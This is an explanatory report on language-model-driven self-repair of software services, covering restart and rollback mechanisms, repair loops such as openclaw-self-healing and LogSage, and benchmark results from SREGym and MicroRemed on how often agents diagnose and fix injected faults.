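# Automated self-repair of software services by language models

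## What is a self-repairing service, and what did language models change?

A self-repairing service is software that runs continuously, such as a website or a payment system, with programs that detect when it fails and try to restore it without waiting for a person. Engineers have built such programs for more than twenty years. Most of them restart the failed software, return it to an earlier version, or run a repair written in advance. More recent systems add a large language model, which reads the records of the failure and writes a new repair. Some of these systems also run that repair on the live service.

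### A failure that a restart cannot cure

Suppose an engineer at a small booking site edits its configuration, the file of settings that the site's program reads when it starts. She means to set the port, the number that directs network traffic to one program on a machine, to 8080, but types 80800. The highest valid port number is 65535, so at the next start the program rejects the setting. It writes an error message to its log (a running record of events) and exits, which takes the site down.

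Two simple mechanisms usually cover such a case. A health check is an automatic test of whether the service works; here it might request the front page every few seconds and look for the code that signals success. A supervisor is a program outside the service that restarts it when it exits or fails the health check. On most Linux machines the supervisor is systemd. Companies with many machines often use Kubernetes, which runs programs in self-contained packages called containers and restarts any that stop.

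Fox explained in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002) why restarting is useful. A restart returns a program to its start state, which engineers typically understand well and have tested heavily, and it clears away stale resources and corrupted data. Restarting also helps when the problem was outside the program and has since gone away. If the booking site had exited because its database was unreachable for a minute, the first restart after the database came back would have brought the site back up.

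The extra zero is still in the file, so the program reads it again and exits again, and the service enters a crash loop. According to Kubernetes' documentation page *Pod Lifecycle*, the system waits 10 seconds before restarting the container, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes, and resets the delay only after the container has run for ten minutes without trouble. Kubernetes' *KEP-4603* (2024), a proposal to shorten these delays, explains that they double because the restarting program cannot determine why the container stopped, and the biggest risk is a container that will never recover and overloads the machine with its restart attempts. By the proposal's calculation, a container that crashes ten seconds after every start restarts about ten times in its first half hour.

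For the booking site, all ten would fail in the same way. The Kubernetes documentation lists configuration errors among the usual causes of a crash loop and recommends checking the logs, "often the most direct way to diagnose the issue". That advice is meant for a person, since the restart mechanism does not use the log's contents.

Large companies have the same trouble on a larger scale. On 12 June 2025, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases used by Service Control, a Google program that checks customers' quotas. According to Google's incident report, excerpted by Willison (2025), the data reached every region within seconds, and the program went into a crash loop worldwide because it had no code to handle the blanks. Google had released the program region by region as a precaution, but the faulty code never ran during that release because only a policy change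 of this kind could trigger it.

The other long-standing remedy is rollback, which returns all or part of a system to an earlier recorded state. For the booking site, it would probably be enough to restore the known-good configuration, a saved copy of the settings with which the service last ran correctly. Cloudflare, whose network delivers traffic for many websites, made restoring a known-good configuration its preferred response where possible after an outage in November 2025. Rollback doesn't work when nobody saved a copy or when the program has since moved to a version that rejects the old file. It also discards any other changes the engineer made in the same edit.

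Rollback also ends the outage without revealing its cause. Engineers distinguish mitigation (ending the harm to users) from diagnosis (finding the cause). They can mitigate the outage by restoring yesterday's file without having found the extra zero. The engineer still wants her change, so she may well put the same line back an hour later. Netflix (2016), in a talk on its repair system, advised other companies to discourage habits that "focus on long term mitigation rather than fixing the root-cause".

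This leaves failures that persist through every restart and have no clean copy to return to. The log often describes them in more or less plain English, which language models can read. Given the log and the file, a model can connect the error message with the line, change 80800 to 8080 and start the service. But it has to infer which number the engineer intended, because the log shows only that 80800 is impossible. The program would also start with 8000, though visitors might still be unable to reach it.

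### From autonomic computing to fixed scripts

People wanted to automate this work before language models existed. In October 2001 IBM published a manifesto warning that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. It proposed autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes a design in which a manager program looks after each component by repeating four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge about the system. At the booking site, monitoring would collect the failed health check and the log, analysis would trace the error to the configuration file, planning would choose a remedy and execution would apply it.

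*AI-driven self-healing across the edge–cloud continuum* (Bonilla, Diaz-de-Arcaya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 99 studies and still used the cycle to describe how self-healing systems work, with language models now doing part of the planning and repair.

Kephart and Chess's idea of self-healing was more modest than the name suggests. Even in their openly futuristic sketch, a person wrote the new code. A diagnosis component would analyse the log files, and the system would match the result against known software patches, install the right one and test again. If no patch existed, it would alert a programmer. In their worked example, an accounting system installs five new modules, and tests find faulty output in three of them within minutes. The system immediately returns to the old version, infers from the logs which module caused the fault, and sends a ticket to a developer, who debugs the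 module.

Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford took a different starting point, which they called recovery-oriented computing. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, argued that failures of hardware, software and people are inevitable and that designers should put their effort into recovery. Fox gave the argument in numbers. Availability, the share of time a service is up, is

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

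where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. A service that runs 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to recover is available 99.0% of the time. Cutting recovery to one hour raises that to 99.9%. To get the same gain from sturdier software, the engineers would have to stretch the time between failures to 10,000 hours.

Fox added that short outages do less harm than long ones, even when the total downtime is the same. eBay had a 280-minute outage in April 2002 that made the news. One six-minute outage a week would have given about the same availability over a year, but probably wouldn't have been reported. He also reported that operator error caused more than half of outages, which is why the programme included work on an undo function for administrators. The formula counts a service only as up or down, so an automatic repair that quickly restores a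 service but leaves it giving wrong answers counts as a success.

Large operators meanwhile built simpler systems that ran a set script for each kind of alert. Facebook's version, FBAR (Facebook Auto-Remediation), dates from 2011 and grew out of scripts that one engineer wrote when he had time. In its account of the system, Facebook gives the example of a web server with a bad hard drive. The monitoring system raises an alert, and FBAR fetches it and runs a series of prepared plugins in order. The first confirms and classifies the damage, and another takes the server out of service and flags it for a new part. A technician swaps the drive, and FBAR checks the machine and returns it to service. Facebook said that FBAR did the work of about 200 full-time administrators across more than half of its infrastructure, with two engineers maintaining it. Facebook does not explain in the account how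 it arrived at these figures.

Netflix built a similar platform, Winston, to run its runbooks, which are written procedures for handling known problems. Winston runs on the open-source engine StackStorm, whose project describes it as first-line support for repeatable tasks. The same idea works on a single machine. Red Hat shows how to make systemd launch a recovery script when a service fails, for instance when a known bug means a cache file must be deleted after each crash.

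These systems used machine learning in a narrow role before they used language models. In the later pipeline that Meta (2021) described, configuration files matched each event to an action, and blocklists and rate limits could hold an action back. For suspected hardware faults, operators could write rules or let a trained model choose, from actions engineers had already written, the one it predicted was most likely to work.

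Fixed scripts work well on failures that recur in the same form. *Fail at Scale*, an article in *ACM Queue*, found that Facebook had fewer incidents when employees were busy with other things. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week when employees write reviews of each other. The article takes this as evidence that the infrastructure largely repairs itself when machines fail, and that changes made by people cause much of the remaining trouble. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with the booking site example. Hard drives break in a few familiar ways, but engineers can get a configuration file wrong in many new ways, most of which no existing script covers.

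### A repair that did not exist before the failure

*Towards Agentic Runtime Healing* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to write the missing script during the failure. Its prototype, Healer, works inside a single running Python program. When the program hits an unforeseen error that would normally crash it, Healer sends a language model the source code, the error message, the location of the error and the current values of the variables. The model returns a short piece of code, which Healer runs on those values. If the code finishes without an error, the program continues from the next line with the altered values. If it fails, the program stops as it would have without Healer. Healer does not change the source code, so the bug remains for the developers to fix.

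Their example comes from SOS, a tool that collects system logs. SOS tries to create a directory that already exists and crashes, losing the logs it has gathered. The model's code adds "_tmp" to the directory name and creates the new directory instead.

On 1,185 errors from four collections of test programs, GPT-4 kept the program running in 72.8% of cases and led to the correct result in 39.6%. In about a third of all cases, the repair prevented the crash but the program finished with a wrong answer. Adding 47 newer problems, to check that the model had not simply seen the tests in training, gave figures of 73.0% and 38.7%. GPT-4 still did better than older methods. Sun and colleagues point out that retrying or rolling back would have fixed none of these errors, because they were deterministic, meaning that the same input always causes the same crash. Ignoring each error and carrying on gave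 a correct result in only 4.3% of cases.

The test programs were mostly short exercises, far simpler than a live service with a database, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models achieve. The gap between the two percentages is still more informative, because one measures whether the program is running and the other measures whether it is doing its job.

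Sun and colleagues also read repairs that had kept a program running but led to a wrong result. Some left out part of the original logic, and others dropped the statement that returns a result to the rest of the program. The researchers suggest listing the permitted kinds of change and automatically checking each repair against that list before any code runs. They estimate that three quarters of the repairs they read followed patterns that such a check could recognise. This would restore some of the safety of a fixed list but lose some of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

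The main change language models brought is that nobody has tested a repair when it first runs. Engineers could try out an FBAR plugin before the failure it was meant for, and after a hundred failures they knew how it behaved. A model writes its repair while the service is down, for a situation that may never have occurred before. Bonilla and colleagues describe a "critical validation gap" across the studies they reviewed, which often lack test methods to ensure that AI-generated repairs do not break something else or open a security hole.

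### Five degrees of automation

Not every system that uses a model goes this far. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers from 2020 to 2024 on language models in AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations). They sorted the ways a model can help with a repair into five levels, which they refined through interviews with on-call engineers.

| Degree | What the model does | Who runs the repair |
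|---|---|---|
| Assisted questioning | Answers operators' questions about the system | A person |
| Mitigation solution generation | Suggests remedies, often drawn from past incidents | A person |
| Command recommendation | Recommends an existing script or the next command | A person |
| Script generation | Writes a new script for this failure | A person |
| Automatic execution | Writes the script and runs it | The system |

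Zhang and colleagues write that systems before language models only suggested remedies. That is true of their categories but could mislead, because the categories combine two questions, who writes the repair and who runs it. In 2011, FBAR was already running repairs fully automatically, though people had written all of them.

The rest of this report covers script generation and automatic execution, because in both the model writes something new. A repair script is the commands, code or configuration edits that the model writes, and a repair agent is a model with tools to read and change a system's state. Zhang and colleagues could cite only five works on automatic execution, and they judged that its practical effectiveness "remains to be verified". With script generation, a person still reviews the script before it runs, and that review may be the only check on a script that nobody has tried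 before.

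## How does a repair run go, from failed health check to fallback?

Most of a repair loop is ordinary fixed code that detects the failure, decides when the model may start, limits what the model can do and tests the result. The model reads the evidence and writes the repair. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) splits the cycle into eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. The paper proposes this design but does not test it. The design handles known failures with fixed rules and uses the model only for failures that need interpretation.

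A minimal loop looks like this, with F for fixed code and M for the model:

```
F  when the health check fails:
F      restart the service, waiting longer each time
F      if it recovers, stop
F      until it has failed for LIMIT minutes, keep trying
F  save a copy of the current configuration
F  shorten the log
M  read the log and configuration, write a repair script
F  if the script contains a forbidden command, go to FALLBACK
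F  run the script; stop it when time runs out
F  if the success check passes, record the repair and stop
F  FALLBACK: restore the known-good configuration, restart
F  if the success check still fails, message a person
```

In this kind of run, the model responds only once, with a script. Some systems instead give it a command line, and it reads files, edits them and restarts the service in whatever order it chooses until it finishes or runs out of time.

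The open-source project openclaw-self-healing works that way. It monitors the gateway of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on your own computer. The gateway is the long-running process that connects the agents to language models. The project's README for version 3.4, ramsbaby's *OpenClaw Self-Healing System* (2026), describes five levels.

| Level | When it acts | What it does | Who decides |
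|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before every start | Checks the program file, keys and configuration | Fixed code, which opens a model session if the check fails |
| 1 | After any crash | Restarts the gateway within 30 seconds | Fixed code |
| 2 | After repeated crashes | Checks process, web response and memory every 3 minutes; restarts after 10, 30, 90, 180, then 600 seconds | Fixed code |
| 3 | After 30 minutes of failure | Reads logs, diagnoses, repairs | The model |
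| 4 | When all else has failed | Sends a message by Discord, Slack or Telegram | Fixed code, then a person |

### When the model gets its turn

Someone has to decide how long a service must fail its health checks before the loop calls the model. If the loop calls it after one failed check, the model may start editing files when the actual problem is a database that will be back in a minute. But a half-hour delay makes visitors wait at least that long for a repair.

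The project has lengthened the wait between a failure and the start of the model. According to OpenClaw Self-Healing System's *Changelog* (2026), version 1.0.0 came out on 6 February 2026 with a health check every 300 seconds and three retries. In an early README of *OpenClaw Self-Healing System* with the same settings, the model starts after five minutes of failure, and the test instructions allow about eight minutes from the fault to the model session. By version 3.4, the wait was 30 minutes.

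*I Finally Fixed My AI Self-Healing System*, by ramsbaby, reports that version 3.0.0 never started the model. After 30 failed checks it wrote "Escalating to Level 3" to its log, but the code then contained only a note to add the command that would start the model. The gap went unnoticed for weeks because restarts worked and the log kept filling with entries. Only a test failure lasting more than 30 minutes would have exposed it. Version 3.1.0 added the command, which runs after 30 failed checks at one check a minute. The README for version 3.4 lists the same release of the watchdog script but gives a check every three minutes. If the count is still 30, the model now starts after 90 minutes.

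These checks catch a gateway that has stopped answering. A service that still answers but has begun to make more errors needs another trigger, and Suresh (2026), in *How My Agents Self-Heal in Production*, describes one from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents. For each kind of error, fixed code works out the hourly average λ over the past seven days. It then counts the errors, k, in the 60 minutes after a new version goes live, and flags the error if so high a count would be unlikely at the old rate:

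P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i! < 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k − 1

This is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a steady rate. Suppose an error occurred 336 times in the past week, an average of two per hour, so λ is 2. The probability of five or more errors in the hour after release is 5.3%, so five errors are treated as noise. Six errors raise a flag, because the probability of six or more is only 1.7%. A service with a hundred kinds of error could still average up to five false flags per release.

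Errors also tend to come in bursts, for instance when another company's service goes down, and Suresh acknowledges that this breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Before any repair starts, a model therefore examines each flagged error and must connect it to a particular line of the new code.

### What the model reads

Take the booking site again, where the engineer typed 80800 for 8080. The restarts have failed, and the log ends like this:

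```
09:14:02 INFO  booking-site starting
09:14:02 INFO  reading /etc/booking/site.conf
09:14:03 WARN  cache directory 91% full
09:14:03 INFO  connected to database
09:14:03 ERROR site.conf line 12: port 80800 not in 1-65535
09:14:03 INFO  exiting with status 1
```

A model can easily handle six lines, but real logs can run to hundreds of thousands, and giving it the full log works badly. *LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) compared 11 ways of preparing logs from 35 failed software builds and scored the diagnoses of three models on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.353 with the full log and 0.614 with only the last 200 lines. A simple combined method scored 0.666. It searches the log for failure words, keeps the lines around each match, and falls back on the last 200 lines if the result is too long. This method cost about 3 cents per case, against 39 cents for the full log. The full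 log probably scored so low because the models often gave no diagnosis when the input was too long for them.

Shortening logs can also cause errors. After one compression tool in the comparison cut them to about 800 tokens (words or parts of words), the models gave confident but wrong diagnoses in 13% of cases.

The method used to excerpt the log matters less when the model can go back to the full log. Oin gave one model tools to search and reread it, and the scores for all 11 methods fell between 0.69 and 0.75, though the model had to search more when its starting excerpt was poor. The sample is small, and a model drafted the reference answers for one person to check. Newer models have since replaced the three tested, but the broad ranking of methods was the same for all three.

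ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses a more elaborate system called LogSage, described in *A Two-Staged LLM-Based Framework for CI/CD Failure Detection and Remediation* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025). LogSage also reads the logs of failed builds. Fixed code picks out lines with words such as "fatal", "error" or "exit", lines near the end of the log, and lines whose pattern did not occur in the last three successful runs. Xu and colleagues consider the comparison with successful runs the most important. At the booking site, this comparison would show that the cache warning appears every day and that the port error is new.

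LogSage then adds the four lines before each selected line and the six after it, and merges blocks that overlap. The cache warning comes back at this point, as context. If the result is still too long, the code gives each line a weight, for example 10 for a marker of a failed test, and ranks the blocks by density:

density = sum of the weights of a block's lines / number of lines in the block

LogSage ranks blocks by weight per line, so a ten-line block with a total weight of 20 goes ahead of a fifty-line block with a total weight of 50. It adds blocks in that order up to a limit of 22,000 tokens. On 250 test cases its precision was about 98%, counting an answer as correct only if it overlapped at least 90% with the lines that people had marked as the cause. This measures how well LogSage finds the right lines, which is easier than fixing the fault.

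*LogSieve* (2026) tested whether shortening logs changes how GPT-4o categorizes failures. With logs cut by 40% on average, the model put 16 of 20 failures in the same category as it had with the full logs.

All three sets of results come from build logs, which usually stop soon after the fault. A live service may keep logging for hours after the first error, so the last 200 lines of its log may contain only the error's consequences.

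### From prompt to verdict

The selected lines go into a prompt. *I Built a Self-Healing AI System*, an unpublished draft in the openclaw-self-healing project, quotes an early one. The prompt describes the model as an "emergency doctor" for a gateway that has been down for at least five minutes. The model must check the status, logs, configuration and ports, attempt repairs, and confirm that the gateway responds again. The prompt ends with "You have 30 minutes. Save humanity." It contains no prohibitions and no instruction to keep a copy of what the model changes.

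For the booking site, suppose the prompt contains the six log lines and the configuration file and asks for the smallest change that would work. The model returns a script:

```
set -e
sed -i '12s/80800/8080/' /etc/booking/site.conf
booking-site --check-config
systemctl restart booking-site
```

The first line makes the script stop at any error. The others change the number on line 12, have the program test the file without starting, and restart the service.

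Prewritten code can inspect the proposed repair before it runs. A strict rule might allow edits to one file and restarts of one service, and reject everything else. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, built this kind of check for repairs that run inside a paused Python program, a method introduced by Healer. It accepts only a restricted form of Python, without commands that start other programs or load new code. A second check traces whether anything the repair changed could affect operations that developers marked as protected, such as deleting a file. In a trial of 684 cases where the program reached a protected operation after the repair, the second check caught all 342 unsafe cases but also flagged 68% of the safe ones. It flagged 17% of the 545 repaired runs that passed the test in the main experiment.

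openclaw-self-healing is far looser. The version 1.1.0 README of *OpenClaw Self-Healing System* lists what the model may use: the gateway's configuration, its restart command and its logs. But ramsbaby, in *I Built a Self-Healing AI System Using Claude Code as Emergency Doctor*, prints the command that opens the session. It starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with permission prompts switched off, and a comment above it notes "full system access". Nothing in that command holds the model to the list. The firm limit is the clock, which ends the session after 30 minutes.

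A time limit can stop a repair halfway, with one file changed and the next untouched. In tests by Tan and colleagues, nothing automatically reversed the changes a failed attempt had made to shared data, so the next attempt started from the state the last one left. The pseudocode therefore saves a copy before the model starts.

The booking site's success check requests the front page from outside, as a visitor would. The request first reaches a proxy, a program that passes visitors' requests on to the site. The proxy tries port 3000, where the site ran until this morning, and port 8080. With the script above, the site starts on 8080, the front page loads and the loop records the repair. The engineer's change is still in place, with one digit removed.

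But deleting one digit from 80800 can also give 8000 or 8800. Suppose the model picked 8000. The file is valid and the program starts and keeps running, but the front page still fails to load because the proxy does not try port 8000. The hard-coded fallback then restores yesterday's file, the site starts on port 3000, and the front page loads again. This removes her change, so she has to make it again.

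*Gateway Self-Heal Watchdog*, another add-on for OpenClaw, has a fallback that needs no model. It copies the configuration whenever the health check passes. If the gateway is running but fails the check, the add-on restores the copy, restarts the gateway, and keeps the broken file for a person to examine. The openclaw-self-healing add-on has no such step at any of its levels, and it goes straight to sending a message when a model session fails.

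That message can fail too. In the early README, a separate script searches the recovery log every five minutes for the words "MANUAL INTERVENTION REQUIRED" and alerts the owner when it finds them. According to ramsbaby, the installer for version 3.0.0 never created the file meant to hold the key for the model and the address for alerts. On a machine set up with that installer, the model session would have ended at once and the owner would have received no alert.

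### How often openclaw-self-healing needed its model

The README for version 3.4 reports an audit of 14 incidents in February 2026. The system resolved 9 of them (64%) without human help and passed on the other 5. *OpenClaw Self-Healing System* describes only 3 of the 9, and none of those 3 clearly involved the model.

In one incident, the gateway crashed 17 times in a row and recovered through Level 1, a plain restart. In another, something had killed all the services, and they were back in about three minutes. Killed processes usually need only a restart, and three minutes is less than the model's waiting time in any version. In the third, the system fixed a corrupted configuration, also in about three minutes. A model session opened by the check before start could have done this, but that check was only added in version 3.2 and the README does not date the incident, so this case is harder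 to judge.

There is also a simpler explanation. In the Hacker News post *Show HN*, ramsbaby describes Level 2 as running "doctor --fix", a repair command that comes with OpenClaw. The command uses fixed code to save a backup and remove configuration settings the program does not recognise, steps described in its documentation (OpenClaw, 2026).

The README doesn't give a cause or remedy for the other six. According to the draft article, the model level ran twice in two weeks of operation and succeeded both times. If both runs fell within the audit, the model handled two of the nine incidents, and restarts or fixed commands handled the rest. Nobody outside the project can confirm this without logs of the incidents.

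The other success rates are higher and harder to interpret. The early README gives 94% for Levels 1 to 3 combined, and the README for version 1.1.0 gives 99.5%. But in that version's diagram, Level 3 is a script that restarts a stalled watchdog without using a model. The same README lists the longest run between manual interventions as "22+ hours", so the 99.5% may be based on very little operating time. The figure on Hacker News is 99% over three months.

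The rates may count different things. Seventeen crashes that each end in a restart could be counted as seventeen recoveries or as one incident, and if most of the counted recoveries are restarts, the rate will be close to 100% whatever the model does. The 64% is more useful because it has a stated denominator, but it is the success rate of the whole ladder.

### Repairing the live system or proposing a change

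Other teams have the model change the source code rather than act on the running service. The model submits its change as a pull request, a proposal that others can review and test before it takes effect.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a design for this in its guidance on self-healing code. A program with fixed steps searches the logs for Python stack traces, which list the calls that led to an error, and stores a fingerprint of each so that the same error does not start two repairs. The program sends the error and the source code to the model, which returns modified code. The program then opens a pull request for people to review.

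LangChain's system ends the same way. Its coding agent, Open SWE, writes the fix, and Suresh gets a notification to review it. Meanwhile, the broken version stays live. The system counts errors for an hour before the agent starts, so users face the fault for at least that long, and longer if the reviewer is unavailable.

At the clothing-rental company airCloset, a second model reviews the fixes that the first model writes. In *Fixed Before Anyone Notices, Stronger After Every Fix*, Tsuji reports a median of 30 to 60 minutes from alert to recovery, including 3 to 8 minutes to investigate and write the fix and 20 to 45 minutes to review it. The reviewer runs in a separate session and sees the proposed change and the company's guidelines, but not the first model's reasoning. If it approves the change and the automatic tests pass, the change goes live, usually with no person involved.

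airCloset merged 115 such fixes in 30 days. Of these, 54 dealt with failed deployments that had not reached users, and 25 of the remaining 61 came from a single service, so some of the fixes may not have lasted. Tsuji gives no figure for fixes that went live and failed. Fixed code ignores a repeat of the same alert for four hours, to keep the system from piling up fixes for one fault, and leaves any alert about credentials to people.

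| | Acting on the live system | Proposing a code change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed once the model starts | 25 seconds in one recovery that openclaw-self-healing reports; 30 minutes at most | About 25 minutes to an hour at airCloset; at LangChain, until someone reviews it |
| If the repair is wrong | It takes effect at once | Review may stop it |
| Users in the meantime | The agent may restart or change the service they are using | The fault continues unless something else ends it |
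| Suited to | Configuration, stuck processes, full disks | Bugs in the program, and configuration stored with the code |

A code change also cannot fix faults outside the code. When an access key for GitHub expired at airCloset, the model found the cause, changed nothing and told the operators to replace the key. Live repair, as with Healer, leaves the bug in the code. In the tests of live repair by Tan and colleagues, the best agent got the program to run to the end in 38% of 265 crashes, and to give the right result in 29%.

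Suresh would like to roll back at once when the errors are severe and the cause is uncertain, and to write a fix when the cause is clear. At the booking site, a prewritten script could restore yesterday's file within a minute or so, and the model could then propose port 8080 in a pull request. If the model proposed 8000 instead, the engineer could correct the number before the change went live.

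## How often do repairs written by a model succeed?

The 14 incidents that openclaw-self-healing reports are too few to show how often a model's repairs work. Researchers get larger samples by breaking test systems on purpose and asking a repair agent to fix them. In the most detailed of these tests, published in 2026, agents ended the failure in 40% to 79% of runs, depending on the agent and the model. Most agents did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure, and they sometimes fixed a system without finding out what was wrong.

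### Ninety failures in live test systems

The test comes from *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), named after site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping services running. Each run starts an application, for instance a hotel reservation site or a social network, on a Kubernetes cluster with simulated user traffic. Prewritten code then injects one or more faults. Some, such as a wrong port or a missing setting, resemble the extra zero at the booking site. Others lie deeper, in the operating system or the disks.

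The agent can search logs and performance figures, trace a request's path through the application, and run commands that change the cluster. It has 30 minutes to make two submissions, first a written diagnosis and then a signal that it has finished the repair. The agent gets no feedback on whether its diagnosis was right.

A language model scores the diagnosis by comparing it with the true cause. It answers nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach:

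score = number of yes answers / 9, with a pass at 7/9

A diagnosis that names the right component and the right effects but entirely misses the nature of the fault gets 6/9 and fails. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the model behind two of the four agents tested. Its judgments matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Two other models tried as judges matched the expert 85 and 88 times.

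Checking a mitigation needs no such judgement, because predefined code for each failure tests whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy again. The tests use measures such as the share of user requests that succeed.

Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, a research agent built for this kind of work, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each combination of agent and model tried to repair every failure three times, for a total of 270 runs. The researchers then repeated all the runs with added noise, which consisted of brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another program restarting.

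| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both | Both, with noise | Both, on 13 new kinds of failure (no noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% | 15.4% |

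Changing the model inside Stratus changed its mitigation rate by 38 points, while the rates for Stratus and Claude Code with the same model differed by only three points. Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every combination of agent and model, to 38.1% in the worst case. It affected mitigation rates less, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, often because it ran out of time.

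The last column matters most for a repair loop meant to handle unexpected failures. Of the 90 failures, 34 come from older benchmarks and 43 are similar to those. The other 13 involve failing hardware, overloads and other problems that the older benchmarks leave out. On these 13, the agents found the cause and fixed the system in only 10% to 28% of runs. The sample is small, at 39 runs per combination. Claude Code scored 28.2% on these failures without noise and 48.7% with noise. Noise shouldn't help, so the true rates could easily be ten points away from those in the table.

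### Disk errors, overloads and the first plausible anomaly

In one of the new tests, a disk returns occasional errors when programs read from it. The databases on that machine crash with the message "read: input/output error". An experienced engineer would probably suspect the disk and check the operating system's messages or the drive's own health report. In nine runs, three for each agent, no diagnosis scored above 0.22, which is two of nine questions correct. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's failure to handle the error. No diagnosis mentioned that the hardware might be defective.

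The overload tests are harder to reason about, because the original trigger has gone by the time the agent starts work. In the hotel application, each call from one component to another times out after 50 milliseconds, and the caller retries up to 30 times, so one call can turn into 31. The site is already busy with 3,000 requests per second when a short burst of work on the processor slows replies past 50 milliseconds. Calls time out, and the retries keep the system too busy to answer in time even after the burst has ended, which engineers call a metastable failure.

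Each of these tests combines a bad setting with a limit on computing resources. The agents usually found the bad setting but almost never found the limit, which produces no error message. No agent worked out how the two interacted. The agents still ended some overloads by correcting the setting and restarting the services, which clears the backlog.

Other runs went badly wrong. In one, a setting made the programs clean up their memory far too often. The agent never checked that setting. Instead, it noticed an unexplained gap of about 300 milliseconds in the traces and concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. It then tried to remove this rule, which did not exist.

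Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to take the first plausible anomaly for the cause. In one test, an online shop's front-end program was missing a setting. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the tracing tools. Neither agent looked at the front end in any run. In another test, a database had the wrong password. One agent considered the password several times but still blamed a shortage of memory, although the evidence pointed to a failed login.

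The booking site's log could mislead an agent in this way. The warning that the cache directory is 91% full comes before the error about the port. An agent that stopped reading at the warning would empty the cache and restart the site, which would then exit again.

More searching alone would not fix this. The agents ran an average of 19 to 28 read-only commands before changing anything, but once they had written down a cause, they tended to interpret later evidence as support for it. *Diviner* (2026), which draws on several thousand reviewed incidents in recommendation and ranking systems, argues that an agent must keep competing explanations open and choose checks that distinguish between them.

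### Repairing a system without knowing the cause

SREGym scores diagnosis and mitigation separately. With the runs with noise included, mitigation succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one.

Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 ended the failure in 78.5% of runs, and in 54.8% of runs it also had the right diagnosis. In the remaining 23.7% of runs, it fixed the system after submitting a wrong diagnosis. These runs make up three in ten of its successful repairs. For the other combinations, this share ranges from about one in six to one in three.

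Some of these successes came from matching a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy. In others, the failure persisted, so the agent dropped its first explanation and tried again. Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. A "wrong diagnosis" here means that the agent's first written diagnosis was wrong, and it may have found the cause later.

The gap may also be larger than the benefit of a correct diagnosis, because failures that are hard to diagnose are often hard to fix for the same reason. The agents might have done worse on those failures even if they had been given the correct diagnosis.

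A loop that strictly barred an agent from acting before it knew the cause would lose a good part of the successful repairs. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since the agent can't tell which of its diagnoses are correct. But after a wrong diagnosis, between 38% and 78% of runs ended with the system still broken, and by then the agent may have changed several things. SREGym counts such a run as a failure, the same as a run in which the agent changed nothing, though changing nothing is clearly better on a live service.

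*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes eight incidents over ten days in one production system. The agent eventually found the right answer each time, but it often announced a wrong cause first, released a fix for it and then had to withdraw the fix. Each wrong guess required a full release of new code, and the team made two to four releases on every day with an incident. In one incident, the team instead tested six explanations by measurement and rejected all six before changing a single setting, which fixed the problem.

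Whether an agent should test its diagnosis before acting seems to depend on the action. Restarting a service or restoring a configuration file takes little time or effort, so the agent can try it on a hunch, provided the loop can reverse it. Before doing anything slow, expensive or hard to reverse, the agent should run a check that could prove its explanation wrong. Claude Code and Codex already tend towards low-effort actions. Roughly a third of their changes were restarts of part of the application.

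### Writing scripts for a known fault

SREGym's agents have to investigate failures and repair them. In November 2025, a group led by Lingzhe Zhang at Peking University introduced MicroRemed, a benchmark that tests only repair. It gives the model the name of the faulty service and the type of failure, and the model has to write the repair script.

The script is a playbook for Ansible, a widely used tool for administering many machines. A playbook lists the machines and the steps to carry out on them, in a structured format that people can read and reuse. For the booking site it might look like this:

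```
- hosts: booking
  tasks:
    - name: Correct the port
      replace:
        path: /etc/booking/site.conf
        regexp: '80800'
        replace: '8080'
    - name: Restart the site
      service:
        name: booking-site
        state: restarted
```

MicroRemed runs the playbook and checks whether the injected fault is gone. It covers seven types of failure: overloaded processors, memory and disks, lost and delayed network traffic, stopped programs, and configuration errors. The tests run on three applications at three levels of difficulty.

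*E2E-REME* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2026) gave nine general models the diagnosis of each failure and tested whether they could repair it. None repaired more than half of the failures, even at the easiest level. The best overall, Qwen3-Plus, repaired 48% of the easy cases and 31% of the hard ones on Train-Ticket, a mock railway booking system. These rates are surprisingly low for models that already had the diagnosis, but the paper did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

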